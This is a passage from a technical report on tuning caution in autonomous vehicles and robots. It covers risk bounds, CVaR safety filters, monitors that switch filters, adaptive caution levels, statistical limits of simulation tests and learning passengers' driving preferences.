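| Lane change | Risk bound 1% | 99.8% | 23.19 |
| Lane change | Risk bound 0.1% | 100% | 24.67 |
| Lane change | Cautious | 100% | 26.74 |

Huang and colleagues then varied the bound for the left turn. Tight bounds avoided collisions but made the turn slower, because the planner had to observe the oncoming car longer before the estimated risk fell below the bound. Loose bounds lowered the success rate because the software sometimes misclassified an oncoming car as yielding when it was driving on. If the software wrongly estimates a 95% chance of yielding, a 10% bound lets the autonomous car turn at once, while a 0.1% bound makes it wait for more observations,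 which will often correct the error. At a bound of 100%, the planner behaved like the optimistic one.

The average times cover only the runs without a collision, which makes the optimistic planner look faster. If each of its 432 crashes had delayed the car by 9 seconds, its average left turn would have taken as long as that of the planner with the 0.1% bound. Evaluators should therefore state how they count failed runs in the average.

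### The shape of the curve

In the lane-change results, each extra second of travel prevented fewer collisions as the planner became more cautious. Going from the optimistic planner to the 1% bound added 3.99 seconds per run and cut collisions from 714 to 2 per 1,000, or about 5.6 seconds of travel for each collision avoided. Tightening the bound to 0.1% added another 1.48 seconds per run and removed the last two collisions. That is about 12 minutes of travel per collision avoided, which is still worthwhile if the difference is real. The cautious planner added a further 2.07 seconds per run without reducing collisions, since the 0.1% bound already had none.

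Too much caution can also reduce safety. Jardali, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, varied a barrier setting that limits what share of its safety margin a simulated racing car may use up in one control step. A run succeeded if the car drove for 200 seconds without colliding or leaving the track. The table combines their results from four tracks, with 25 runs per track at each value.

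| Share of margin per step | Successful runs out of 100 | Worst track | Best track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0% | 28% |
| 15% | 53 | 40% | 68% |
| 30% | 58 | 44% | 68% |
| 50% | 58 | 44% | 84% |
| 70% | 57 | 24% | 80% |
| 95% | 11 | 0% | 16% |

Success rates barely change across the middle of the range but fall sharply at both ends. The failures at 95% are unsurprising, since the car may use up almost its whole margin at once. Jardali and colleagues do not identify what caused the failures at 5%. One plausible cause is that the tight condition often conflicts with the track limits, so their controller, which uses slack, has to violate one or the other. The best value differed between tracks, but 25 runs are too few to distinguish the middle values reliably. A success rate of 68% in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 83%.

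On roads, a hesitant car can also create danger for others. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested five planners in 1,000 busy scenarios taken from recorded traffic, surrounding them with simulated cars that had different driving styles. All five planners caused more collisions among cautious cars than among aggressive ones. The rate rose from 1.9% to 3.6% for the safest planner and from 17.9% to 35.7% for the least safe. One cautious car stood at the entrance to a junction for a whole scenario, and another reversed to make room for a turning car. The planners may have lacked practice with such behaviour, but human drivers might lack it too. A test that counts only the cautious car's own faults would miss this harm.

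Combined scores can hide such effects. *SAFER* (2026) describes a planner that committed fewer infractions after a round of retraining, but got stuck in 11.0% of episodes, up from 6.6%, and completed slightly less of each route. Its overall driving score rose by 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

Some settings stop working before the end of their nominal range. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, use a parameter θ that is positive for cautious drivers and negative for risk-seeking ones. They score a plan by

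log(mean of e^(θ × cost)) / θ

If the cost is *x*²/2, where *x* is a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σ², the mean inside the logarithm is 1/√(1 − θσ²). When θ reaches 1/σ², the score becomes infinite and the planner can no longer compare plans. Noisier predictions have a larger σ², which lowers this limit on θ. A cautious setting that works in clear weather could therefore fail in fog, when the passenger is most likely to choose it.

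A company can drop any risk-tolerance value that is both slower and less safe than another. The remaining values trade speed against safety, but a slider with evenly spaced numbers will usually produce uneven changes in behaviour. Spacing the options by their measured effects would give passengers a better idea of what they are choosing.

### One network for many settings

A planner with an explicit risk formula is easy to test at different risk tolerances. A learned driving policy is harder to test this way because training fixes its balance between risk and progress. Training a separate network for each setting would take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to make one network cover the whole range.

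Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, trained a network to cross and merge at junctions with a blocked view. The network estimates the full distribution of future rewards for each possible action, and the software picks the action with the highest CVaR, which is the average reward over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. During training, the software drew that share at random for each episode, so the network learned from both cautious and bold driving.

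The operator can change the share at run time without retraining. Kamran and colleagues call this share α, so their α = 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.9 here. As β fell, the car crossed faster on average but moved less smoothly. A separate safety layer replaced any action that could fail under worst-case assumptions. No setting led to a collision, but lower values of β led to more frequent or harsher emergency interventions.

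Distelzweig and colleagues instead feed the setting into the network. Their reward has weights for collisions, comfort, lane-keeping and other goals. In each training episode, every simulated car draws its own weights at random, and the network receives them along with the car's view of the road, so it learns which behaviour earns the most reward under each set of weights. An engineer can then obtain an aggressive, normal or cautious driver by changing ten weights.

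Changing a single number can have only a weak effect, however. When Distelzweig and colleagues cut the collision weight to a tenth of its normal value, at-fault collisions rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%. This is partly because the collision penalty is the weight plus 0.1 times the speed, so at 9 m/s, cutting the weight from 3 to 0.3 reduces the penalty only from 3.9 to 1.2. Other terms in the reward, such as the penalty for a short time to collision, also still discourage risky driving.

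Driving style can follow its inputs more closely. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a higher speed weight raised the average speed and a higher comfort weight reduced jerk. These trends are useful for a menu of driving styles for passengers, but they do not show that collision risk changes as steadily.

A policy can also take a budget as its input. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network on recorded drives, each labelled with its total reward and safety cost. In the driving tasks, collisions and leaving the road add to the cost. At run time, the operator requests a total reward and sets a cost limit. After every step, the software subtracts that step's reward and cost from these two amounts, and the network chooses the next action based on what remains.

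This works only if the recorded drives contain something like the requested result. The paper derives an error bound proportional to

ε × (1/*a* + 2) × *H*²

Here *a* is the probability that a recorded drive from the same starting point had the requested reward and cost, *H* is the number of steps, and ε limits how often events depart from a predictable course. If *a* falls from 10% to 0.1%, the middle factor grows from 12 to 1,002. A request for a very fast and very safe trip is therefore more likely to fail when the data contain few such trips. Traffic adds to this risk because other drivers are hard to predict. The printed inequality also limits only how far the cost can fall below its target, but a safety guarantee must limit how far the cost can rise above it.

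In tests on nine simulated driving tasks, one network per task handled cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. On average over the three limits, its cost stayed below the limit on every task, while an earlier network of the same type exceeded it on two. But these averages don't show whether the network changed its behaviour when the limit changed. A policy that ignored the limit and always incurred a cost of 12 would use 120%, 60% and 30% of the three limits, so its average of 70% would look safe even though it exceeded the tightest limit. The new network's average across the driving tasks was 71%, so only separate results for each limit could rule out the same problem.

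*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that choosing actions one at a time makes it hard to control the cost of a whole trajectory. Its planner generates trajectories under a cost limit that the operator can change without retraining, and it met the limit on 36 of 38 tasks. That is a good result for research, but the planner still needs an independent safety check because it missed the limit on two tasks.

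### Moving along the curve and shifting it

When a new planner is both safer and faster, its risk setting may not be the reason. In the left-turn test by Huang and colleagues, the planner with a 0.1% risk bound and the cautious planner both avoided every collision, but the bounded planner was 0.96 seconds faster. It saved this time by recognising the other driver's intent, which let the car stop waiting once the oncoming car had clearly begun to yield. Better prediction improved the available trade-off between safety and speed, and the risk bound set the balance between them.

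Worse perception shifts the curve the other way, as Kamran and colleagues found when they added errors to the measured positions and speeds of other cars. With exact measurements, the car crossed in 9.80 seconds at the fastest setting and scored 25.0 on their index of emergency interventions. With the errors, it scored about the same at the smoothest setting, 25.5, but took 11.08 seconds. The errors therefore added about 1.3 seconds at about the same level of intervention. This estimate is rough because it rests on 30 scenarios and because Kamran and colleagues picked the fastest and smoothest settings after seeing the results.

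Comparing two planners at one shared setting can mislead. Beklaryan and colleagues gave their planner and an older one the same 1.88 m clearance. Neither collided in 100 runs, and the new planner had a lower task cost, 7.29 against 9.95. But the older planner's closest approach to another vehicle averaged 1.98 m, compared with 0.77 m for the new one. The same setting may make the older planner more conservative, and a smaller clearance might have lowered its cost without causing collisions. With no added clearance, the new planner did worse on both measures, with 67 collisions against 52 and a slightly higher cost. The two planners' trade-off curves may therefore cross, and only a full sweep of clearances for both would show where each is better.

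### How many runs are enough

A test without collisions does not prove that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no collisions in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

For 300 runs without a collision, the upper limit on the collision rate is about 1%. At that rate, a robotaxi making 20 unprotected left turns a day would crash about once every five days.

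The 1,000 successful left turns by Huang and colleagues are consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.3%, three times their bound of 0.1%. They would have needed about 3,000 collision-free runs to support that bound. Their lane-change results also cannot show whether collision rates differ between the two bounds, because even if the true rates were equal, two collisions would both fall under the same bound half the time.

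Detecting a difference between two settings usually takes more runs than showing that one is fairly safe. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a collision rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 4,700 independent runs at each setting. Comparing near misses and closest distances takes fewer runs, but these measures are poor predictors of failures that come without warning, such as when the sensors never detect a pedestrian.

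Using the same scenarios for both settings can reduce the number of runs needed. In the collision-weight test by Distelzweig and colleagues, the rise from 3.7% to 4.9% means about 12 more collisions in 1,000 scenarios. If 12 scenarios changed from safe to collision and none changed back, the evidence would be strong. If 40 changed from safe to collision and 28 changed back, the difference could easily be chance. Both cases give the same totals, so an evaluator should publish the number of changes in each direction.

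Repeating a scenario also adds less information than testing a new one. If an engineer runs 30 scenarios ten times each and all repeats of a scenario end the same way, the 300 runs amount to only 30 independent results. If there are no collisions, the upper limit on the collision rate is nearly 10% rather than 1%.

### From simulation to the road

Running more simulations makes the estimated collision rate more precise without making the simulation more realistic. Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners in the same 1,000 scenarios, changing only the software that controlled the other cars. The table gives their results for a learned planner and a simple rule-based one that follows its lane and keeps its distance.

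| Other cars | Learned: at-fault collisions | Learned: reached goal | Rule-based: at-fault collisions | Rule-based: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, as in the planner's training | 0.5% | 96.9% | 1.5% | 21.0% |
| Simple rules | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.7% | 15.4% |
| Model trained on recorded traffic | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Recorded paths, with no reactions | 21.2% | 63.7% | 3.6% | 12.4% |

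The learned planner's collision rate varied by a factor of about 40. It was lowest among cars that behaved like those the planner had trained with, and highest among cars that followed their recorded paths regardless of what the planner did. Neither extreme matches real traffic, where drivers react, but not in the ways the planner encountered in training. The learned planner caused fewer collisions than the rule-based one in the first row, but more in the others.

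The measured collision rate also depends on the choice of scenarios. Driving among cars that followed simple rules, the learned planner caused collisions in 4.0% of the busy scenarios but in only 1.4% of scenarios drawn at random from the same recordings. To estimate the collision rate on real roads, an evaluator has to weight each kind of situation by how often the fleet will encounter it, and the rarest kinds may be missing from the recordings.

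Simulated sensors can be unrealistically good, too. Huang and colleagues gave their planner the exact position of every other car, so their results reflect errors in judging intent but not in locating cars. On a real road, the planner could make both kinds of error, so a tight bound might cause longer waits, more collisions or both.

Simulation is more dependable for rejecting settings than for certifying them. If a setting causes frequent collisions under every plausible traffic model, the company has good reason not to use it on real roads. For the remaining settings, engineers can compare simulated and real drives on everyday events, such as hard braking and the gaps a car accepts at junctions. Agreement on these makes the simulated curve more credible, but measuring the rate of serious collisions still takes far more driving than a test fleet can do in a few weeks.

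## Adjusting caution automatically during a drive

A trade-off curve averages over many scenes, so the caution level a company picks from it may suit an open road but not a crowded junction on the same drive. Software can adjust the level as the vehicle drives, but its designers must decide what should trigger a change and how large it can be.

### Where a fixed level fails

A very high caution level can leave the vehicle with no permitted move, because when several obstacles are moving around it, every command may carry more estimated risk than the level allows. A low caution level permits more moves but lets the vehicle come close to hazards, which is most dangerous at high speed.

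*Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured both failures in simulation, where a robot had to get past five moving obstacles that did not give way. A filter limited the CVaR of a barrier function, and the researchers either fixed the caution level β or let software adjust it. Each row is based on about 120 runs.

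| Caution level β | Reached the goal | Collided | No permitted move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.99 | 68.1% | 0.7% | 31.1% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 74.1% | 5.2% | 20.7% |
| Adjusted by software | 91.7% | 5.8% | 0% |

When caution was adjusted automatically, the software always found a permitted move, but the robot collided about as often as at the lax level. The strict level's 0.7% collision rate makes it look safer than it is, because runs in which the software found no permitted move counted as failures, not collisions. A real car with no permitted move would still have to do something.

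Safety and performance do not conflict in some tasks. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) compares learned navigation policies at caution levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and both success and safety improved as caution rose. At 0.9, the robot completed 98.3% of simulated runs and 90.0% of real ones. A designer who sees this pattern when testing a range of caution levels has no reason to relax caution.

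### Human limits and automatic changes

Where adjustment does help, a common design has a person decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and software decide from moment to moment how much of that risk to take. An early example is the planner in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), whose users set risk bounds for parts of a plan while the software chose the controls and the schedule.

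Wang and colleagues' adjustment rule works the same way. At each step, the software first tries a β close to 1. If no command meets the condition, it lowers β a little and tries again, stopping at a floor set by the user (0.5 in the tests). A command that passes at β = 0.8 would also pass at 0.5, because a higher β averages over a smaller share of the worst outcomes, and that average is always at least as bad. The guarantee is therefore never weaker than that of a vehicle fixed at the floor. Sometimes no command passes even at the floor, and the vehicle then needs a fallback.

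Simple rules like this can be hard to tune. In *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot using an adaptive rule of this kind reached its goal through a crowd of 20 obstacles in 52.0% of runs, no better than the 54.6% for a fixed caution level. *DiffCVaR* instead uses a neural network that chooses a caution level and an extra clearance for each nearby obstacle, within a total risk budget set by the user. With this network, the robot succeeded in 97.0% of runs. Success fell to 92.0% when the caution level was fixed and the clearance was still learned. When the clearance was fixed, learning the caution level made almost no difference (85.4% against 84.8%), so adjusting caution helped only when the robot could also make room early by adjusting its clearance.

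*DiffCVaR* lets the user set a budget for the total tail share, the sum of 1 − β over the nearby obstacles, but the budget used in its tests was too loose to guarantee much. The proof guarantees safety over *K* steps with a probability of at least (1 − total)^*K*. The tests used a total of 0.5 and steps of 0.1 seconds, so the guaranteed probability for a seven-second run is 0.5^70, or practically zero. A 99% guarantee for the same run would need a total of about 0.00014. The 97.0% success rate is therefore evidence about what the network learned, with no meaningful support from the proof at this setting.

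Limiting the risk of each decision also does little to limit the risk of a whole trip. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, show that a planner that limits risk over the next *N* steps and replans at every step can, in the worst case, use the full allowance on the first step of every plan. The total risk may then reach *N* times the intended amount. Their planner instead tracks the remaining allowance over time. It adds a small amount at every step and subtracts the estimated risk of each action, including the risk of an emergency stop afterwards. If no plan fits within the remaining allowance, the vehicle stops.

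Suppose the car is waiting at the left turn with an empty risk balance, and the fleet company adds one in a billion per second. After ten seconds, the car can take a gap with an estimated collision risk of one in 100 million. It must then build up the balance again, so the estimated risk over an hour cannot exceed 3.6 in a million. The proof assumes that a stopped vehicle is safe, which is reasonable behind the stop line but not halfway across the oncoming lane. In two simulated driving experiments, the planner was safer and less hesitant than the alternatives, and the researchers also ran it on an autonomous heavy truck.

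### A monitor that counts weak steps

Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, set a budget for commands that only weakly meet a safety condition, which are easier to observe than probability. Their vehicle normally uses a light safety filter, a barrier condition with slack that treats measured positions as exact. A monitor checks how well each command meets the condition and switches to a CVaR filter when too many recent commands have been weak.

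The monitor first computes the safety residual:

*r* = d*h*/d*t* + κ*h*

Here *h* is the safety margin and κ is the barrier rate. A residual of zero means the command only just meets the barrier condition. Suppose a pedestrian is 10 m beyond the required safe distance and κ is 1 per second. If the car closes in at 8 m/s, the residual is −8 + 10 = 2 m/s. At 9.5 m/s the residual is 0.5 m/s, and at 12 m/s it is −2 m/s, which breaks the condition.

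The designer then chooses a margin δ, and a step is good if its residual is at least δ and bad otherwise. With δ = 1 m/s, closing in at 9.5 m/s is a bad step even though it still meets the barrier condition, so the monitor can react before a violation.

Finally, the monitor counts the bad steps in a sliding window of the last *W* steps and compares the count with a budget *M*. Chang and colleagues tested two triggers. The quality trigger switches to the CVaR filter as soon as the count reaches *M*. The feasibility trigger switches only if the count has reached *M* and the solver reports that the light filter has no solution. At high update rates, a solver may give the same report when it has run out of time, so the monitor treats the two cases the same way.

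The CVaR filter draws ten possible positions for the vehicle and ten for the pedestrian, combines them into 100 pairs, and limits the average loss over the worst 5% of pairs. The system switches back to the light filter when enough bad steps have left the window.

### What the certificate guarantees

One bad step rarely causes a collision if the vehicle had margin to spare. The certificate states how many bad steps a window can contain, and how bad they can be, before the margin might be gone. It starts from a bound on the margin after one step:

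next *h* ≥ μ*h* + (1 − μ)*r*/κ, with μ = e^(−κ × step length)

The effect of each residual shrinks by the factor μ at every later step, so bad steps do most damage at the end of the window. The proof assumes this worst order, with *W* − *M* good steps at residual δ followed by *M* bad steps at residual −*R*. The margin at the end is still zero or more if

μ^*M* × (1 − μ^(*W*−*M*)) × δ ≥ (1 − μ^*M*) × *R*

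With κ = 1 per second, steps of 0.05 seconds and a window of 20 steps (one second), μ is 0.951. If four bad steps are allowed, μ⁴ is 0.819 and μ¹⁶ is 0.449, so *R* can be up to 0.819 × 0.551 / 0.181 = 2.49 times δ, and the worst permitted residual is −2.49δ. If ten are allowed, the worst permitted residual is only −0.61δ, because the window has two and a half times as many violations and only ten good steps, instead of 16, to make up for them. Raising δ permits worse violations but also classes more steps as bad.

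The guarantee holds if the window starts in a safe state, it contains at most *M* bad steps, no residual falls below −*R*, and the one-step bound holds for the real vehicle. If the vehicle is already outside the safe set and its brakes cannot bring it back, changing the filter will not help.

The certificate also guarantees safety only at the end of the window. If δ = 1 m/s, the window starts with *h* = 0, and the four bad steps come first, the margin can fall to −0.45 m before the good steps restore it. But because the window slides, the guarantee extends to every later step if the vehicle was safe throughout the first window and the other conditions continue to hold.

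Two of those conditions do not hold automatically. The light filter, as Chang and colleagues define it, penalizes slack but does not cap it, so the residual is not guaranteed to stay above −*R*. The CVaR filter caps slack but targets a residual of zero rather than δ, so its own steps may count as bad and the count can pass *M* after the switch. A designer relying on the certificate should cap the slack in both filters and define what happens when the budget runs out.

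### Does the monitor beat a fixed filter?

Chang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulations in which one, two or three pedestrians crossed the path of a vehicle following a recorded route. A pedestrian's true position could lie up to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 m to either side of the measured one. A run succeeded if the vehicle stayed more than 2.8 m from every pedestrian. The monitor used *W* = 5, *M* = 1, δ = 1 and *R* = 3.8.

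The table shows the results with 5 m uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals assume 300 runs per method, and the last three columns are averages over successful runs only. Tracking error is the distance from the planned route.

| Filter | Successful runs | 95% interval | Closest distance (m) | Tracking error (m) | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light filter only | 67% | 61–72% | 6.3 | 3.9 | 22.4 |
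| CVaR, no slack | 98% | 96–99% | 11.3 | 4.2 | 56.2 |
| CVaR with slack | 97% | 94–98% | 12.0 | 4.3 | 75.3 |
| CVaR, adaptive level | 84% | 79–88% | 7.3 | 5.0 | 76.9 |
| Monitor, feasibility trigger | 94% | 91–96% | 7.1 | 3.2 | 24.2 |
| Monitor, quality trigger | 96% | 93–98% | 8.3 | 3.6 | 25.7 |

The improvement over the light filter is far too large to be chance. The two triggers differ by only six runs in 300, and a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time if they were equally safe. The quality trigger is statistically indistinguishable from the CVaR filter without slack. The feasibility trigger failed 18 times and that filter failed six times. This difference is unlikely to be chance, so the trigger is probably somewhat less safe.

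The tracking results are harder to judge because the paper gives no spread for them. Leaving out failed runs cannot explain the whole advantage, because the feasibility trigger's additional failed runs would need an average error of about 28 m to raise its error to the 4.2 m of the CVaR filter without slack. However, in a further 300 runs with the same δ, the errors were 3.5 m for the feasibility trigger and 4.1 m for the quality trigger. If the conditions were the same, the quality trigger's advantage over the CVaR filter almost disappears.

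In those further runs, the vehicle used the CVaR filter in only about 1% of steps with the feasibility trigger and 3% with the quality trigger. This occasional use brought most of the safety benefit. Raising δ from 0.1 to 2 changed the success rates by at most two percentage points, so δ is a poor control to offer an operator.

The comparison with the adaptive level may be unfair. Chang and colleagues based this baseline on the rule with a floor described above, with candidate levels from 0.01 to 0.50. Their notation, like this report's, uses values near 1 for more caution, so the baseline was never stricter than β = 0.5, while the other CVaR filters used 0.95. The original rule used the opposite convention, in which the same range corresponds to β = 0.99 to 0.50. If the code follows the printed formula, the 84% success rate is weak evidence about adaptive caution.

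Timing is also a concern. An *R* of 3.8 corresponds to steps of 0.02 seconds, so the window covers only a tenth of a second. Every filter in the table needed more than 0.02 seconds per step, which is too long to keep up. With 0.05-second steps, both monitored versions would keep up on average, but the CVaR filters used alone would not.

### Caution by role and terrain

Off-road robots supply the field evidence. Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, describe software for wheeled and four-legged robots that explored tunnels, caves and a mock earthquake site in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency. The software divides the ground into cells and estimates a mean cost and a standard deviation for each, based on hazards such as drops, slopes and mud. It scores a cell by its CVaR, which for a normal distribution is

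mean + *k* × standard deviation

The factor *k* depends only on β and is 0.11 at the bold level (β = 0.05) and 2.06 at the cautious level (β = 0.95). A poorly seen cell with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.22 at the bold level and 0.61 at the cautious level. The maps in *STEP* mark anything above 0.5 as risky. If a closer look reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, the cautious score drops to 0.30 and the cell becomes usable. High caution therefore mainly rules out ground that the robot has not seen well.

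In 50 simulated runs on random maps, paths were typically shorter at β = 0.05, took long detours over safer ground at β = 0.95, and fell between the two at intermediate levels. The simulated robot always had its correct position and followed its path exactly. The runs measured risk in the software's own map rather than falls or collisions, so they show that the setting changes the route but not that it prevents accidents.

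Dixit and colleagues adjust β to suit the robot's role in the mission, since a team may accept more risk for one robot than for another. The software also gradually lowers β if the robot is trapped and the planner finds no feasible path, and continues until one appears.

A separate recovery routine starts when a robot has spent some time in an area marked as lethal. It picks a nearby goal outside the area that the robot can reach in a straight line over as little lethal ground as possible, then raises the risk threshold so that the planner can route the robot across that ground. If the robot still cannot reach the goal, the routine can raise the threshold again.

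The robots got through narrow corridors, cluttered shelving and loose rock in the contest. Dixit and colleagues did not compare fixed and adjusted caution, so the results support the system as a whole but not the adjustment specifically. They also acknowledge that their terrain assessment is the same at all speeds, although a rut that is harmless at walking pace could overturn a fast vehicle.

### Caution by speed

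*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) ties caution to speed on a full-size all-terrain vehicle. After each update, the software raises the caution level, β, by 0.02 if the vehicle is moving faster than 5 m/s and lowers it by 0.02 if the vehicle is moving slower than 2 m/s. Otherwise β stays the same, and it is always kept within the range 0 to 0.8. If the rule runs with each map update, about five times a second, a stationary vehicle goes from the most cautious level to the boldest in eight seconds.

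Each version of the system drove a snowy 1.4 km course once. Without CVaR, the vehicle had two collisions and averaged 4.79 m/s. With CVaR and the speed rule, it had no collisions, needed one human intervention and averaged 4.49 m/s, 6% slower. The difference in collisions could easily be chance, but one incident shows how CVaR can help. The version without CVaR planned a path straight through some traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. The cost estimates for the cones were uncertain, so CVaR raised their cost enough for the vehicle to steer around them.

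This is evidence for using CVaR rather than for adjusting β during a drive. Triest and colleagues did not test a fixed β. Their β stayed at 0.8 for most of the course and dropped to between 0.2 and 0.5 only in a few areas of dense vegetation. A vehicle with β fixed at 0.8 might have done just as well, or it might have got stuck in the vegetation.

Speed is also an incomplete signal of danger. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) criticises methods that map one chosen signal, such as the distance to an obstacle, to a caution level, because a robot that sees only part of its surroundings may miss the risk. The speed rule would lower caution for a slow-moving car whether harmless branches were blocking the road or children were walking around the car.

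### Accepting more risk when stuck

One objection to these rules is that the car may be stuck because the way forward is dangerous, in which case relaxing the standard permits what it was meant to prevent. If a rule keeps relaxing the standard over time, the car can also get past any limit by waiting. In the earlier left-turn example, the car waits at β = 0.95 and goes once β falls below 0.85. If β dropped by 0.02 five times a second while the car stood still, the car would go after 1.2 seconds, even though the gap was no safer.

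Letting the software lower its level of caution, β, is easiest to defend when the rule has a floor. If the filter permits no move, the vehicle may not be safe where it is, and the outcome depends on whatever fallback exists. The software lowers β only as far as it must to find a move, and never below a level that a person accepted in advance. The vehicle is therefore more cautious, whenever it can be, than one that always drives at the floor. The operator should judge the system by its floor, because that is the level it may use in the hardest situations.

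This reply doesn't apply to a routine that can keep raising its risk threshold, as the one in *STEP* can. Raising it repeatedly may be reasonable for a robot alone in a cave, where the alternative is to lose the robot and nobody else is in danger. On a public road, other people would bear much of the added risk, and the car can often stay stopped or ask a human for help.

Relaxing caution late is dangerous, even with a floor. In 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues, removing an extra buffer around approaching obstacles while keeping the adjustable β raised the collision rate from 5.8% to 13.3%. The buffer made the robot turn away sooner, which left it more room when it later had to relax its caution.

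Designers also disagree about what it means when no solution is found. The rule with a floor relaxes, whereas the feasibility trigger of Chang and colleagues switches to a stricter filter. Relaxing suits a filter that starts strict, because its requirements may be too strict to meet. Tightening suits a light filter that ignores uncertainty, because its failure may mean that danger is already close. For a road vehicle, the safer design is to start strict, relax only when no permitted move exists and stopping would itself be dangerous, and count the extra risk against a risk budget for the whole trip. A car waiting behind the stop line has a safe option, so a long wait alone should not lower its caution.

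## Learning a person's preferences from choices and spoken requests

A person has to set the minimum level of caution. Passengers who cannot express that level as a number can still show their preferences by driving, comparing two rides or saying "too fast", and software can turn each of these into a planner setting. This evidence is better for setting comfort and pace than safety, because passengers can feel hard braking but not a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash.

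### Why copying a person's driving can miss

The obvious method is to record how someone drives and make the car do the same. Fridman's prototype did a version of this by learning from its driver how to rank trajectories. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which software searches for the weights on speed, distance and comfort that would make the recorded driving the best choice. The planner then uses those weights, on the assumption that people want to be driven the way they drive.

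*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in a driving simulator. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and turning left at a traffic light. In a second session they rode as passengers through some of the same tasks, grouped into four tests. In each test, the car drove in four styles: the participant's own recorded driving, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. To keep participants from recognizing their own driving, the researchers didn't tell them it was included, changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out steering wobbles.

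The participants rated how much they would want each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at a junction. On average, participants preferred a style more defensive than their own (p = 0.012).

Many also misjudged how they drove. In each test, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% failed to identify their own style. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (0.86), but much less with that of their actual driving (0.40). If a company asked these passengers whether the car should drive like them, they would probably say yes, but a car that copied their driving would be too aggressive for many of them.

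The evidence is weaker than it appears from the p-value. Six of the 15 participants never preferred a driving style different from their own. The significance test also treated each person's four answers as independent, giving about 60 data points from 15 people. The difference was significant in only two of the four driving tests when each was analyzed separately. In one lane-changing test, the average difference was reversed because several people had driven more defensively than the defensive car but still preferred that car. The simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel acceleration or braking.

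Later work suggests that the gap depends on the person and the situation. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, a simulator study by Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, links the preferred style to the scenario and to how much people trust the vehicle. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trusted the technology wanted a car that matched their own driving. In *Personalizing automated driving speed to enhance user experience and performance*, a simulator study with 52 participants, people were more comfortable at their own recorded speed than at 20 km/h above it. Nobody rode at a lower speed, so the result is consistent with people preferring either their own speed or a slower one.

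A person's own driving is therefore a reasonable first guess at how they want the car to drive, perhaps shifted towards caution, but it needs correcting. More recordings of their driving won't help much, because someone who wants a gentler ride than they give themselves may never have driven that way, so the software has no example to copy.

### Learning from pairs of rides

An alternative is to show the passenger two ways of driving and ask which they prefer. Basu, in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, a dissertation that builds on the simulator study, uses pairs of trajectories in this way. The method assumes that each option has a utility, a number for how much this person likes it, and that people usually but not always choose the option with the higher utility. If *d* is the utility of option A minus that of option B, then

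P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*c*))

This is the logistic choice model, and *c* sets how noisy the choices are. When the utility gap is zero, both options are equally likely. With *c* = 1, the chance of choosing the better option is 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. With *c* = 2, a gap of 1 gives only a 62% chance.

Suppose the car at the left turn can wait for a long gap or take a shorter one, and the software considers a cautious passenger and a brisk one equally likely. The slower plan is better by 1 for a cautious passenger, and the faster plan is better by 1 for a brisk one. A cautious passenger would choose the slower plan with a probability of 73%, compared with 27% for a brisk one. If the passenger chooses the slower plan, the odds that they are cautious rise from 1:1 to 2.7:1, a probability of 73%. A second choice of the slower plan multiplies the odds by 2.7 again, to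 7.4:1, or 88%. If the passenger then picks the faster plan, the probability that they are cautious drops back to 73%.

The update treats the two choices as independent evidence. If the passenger chose the slower plan twice because a child was asleep in the back, the second choice adds little evidence and 88% is too high. Noise also slows learning. Real left turns differ in traffic, light and waiting time as well as the plan, and a passenger may react to any of these. If that doubles *c*, the software needs four choices of the slower plan to reach 88%.

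Passengers will tolerate only so many questions, so each one should be useful. One way to choose questions is by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the passenger's preferences. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Comparison | Chance that a cautious passenger picks the slower plan | Chance that a brisk passenger does | Information gained from even odds |
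|---|---|---|---|
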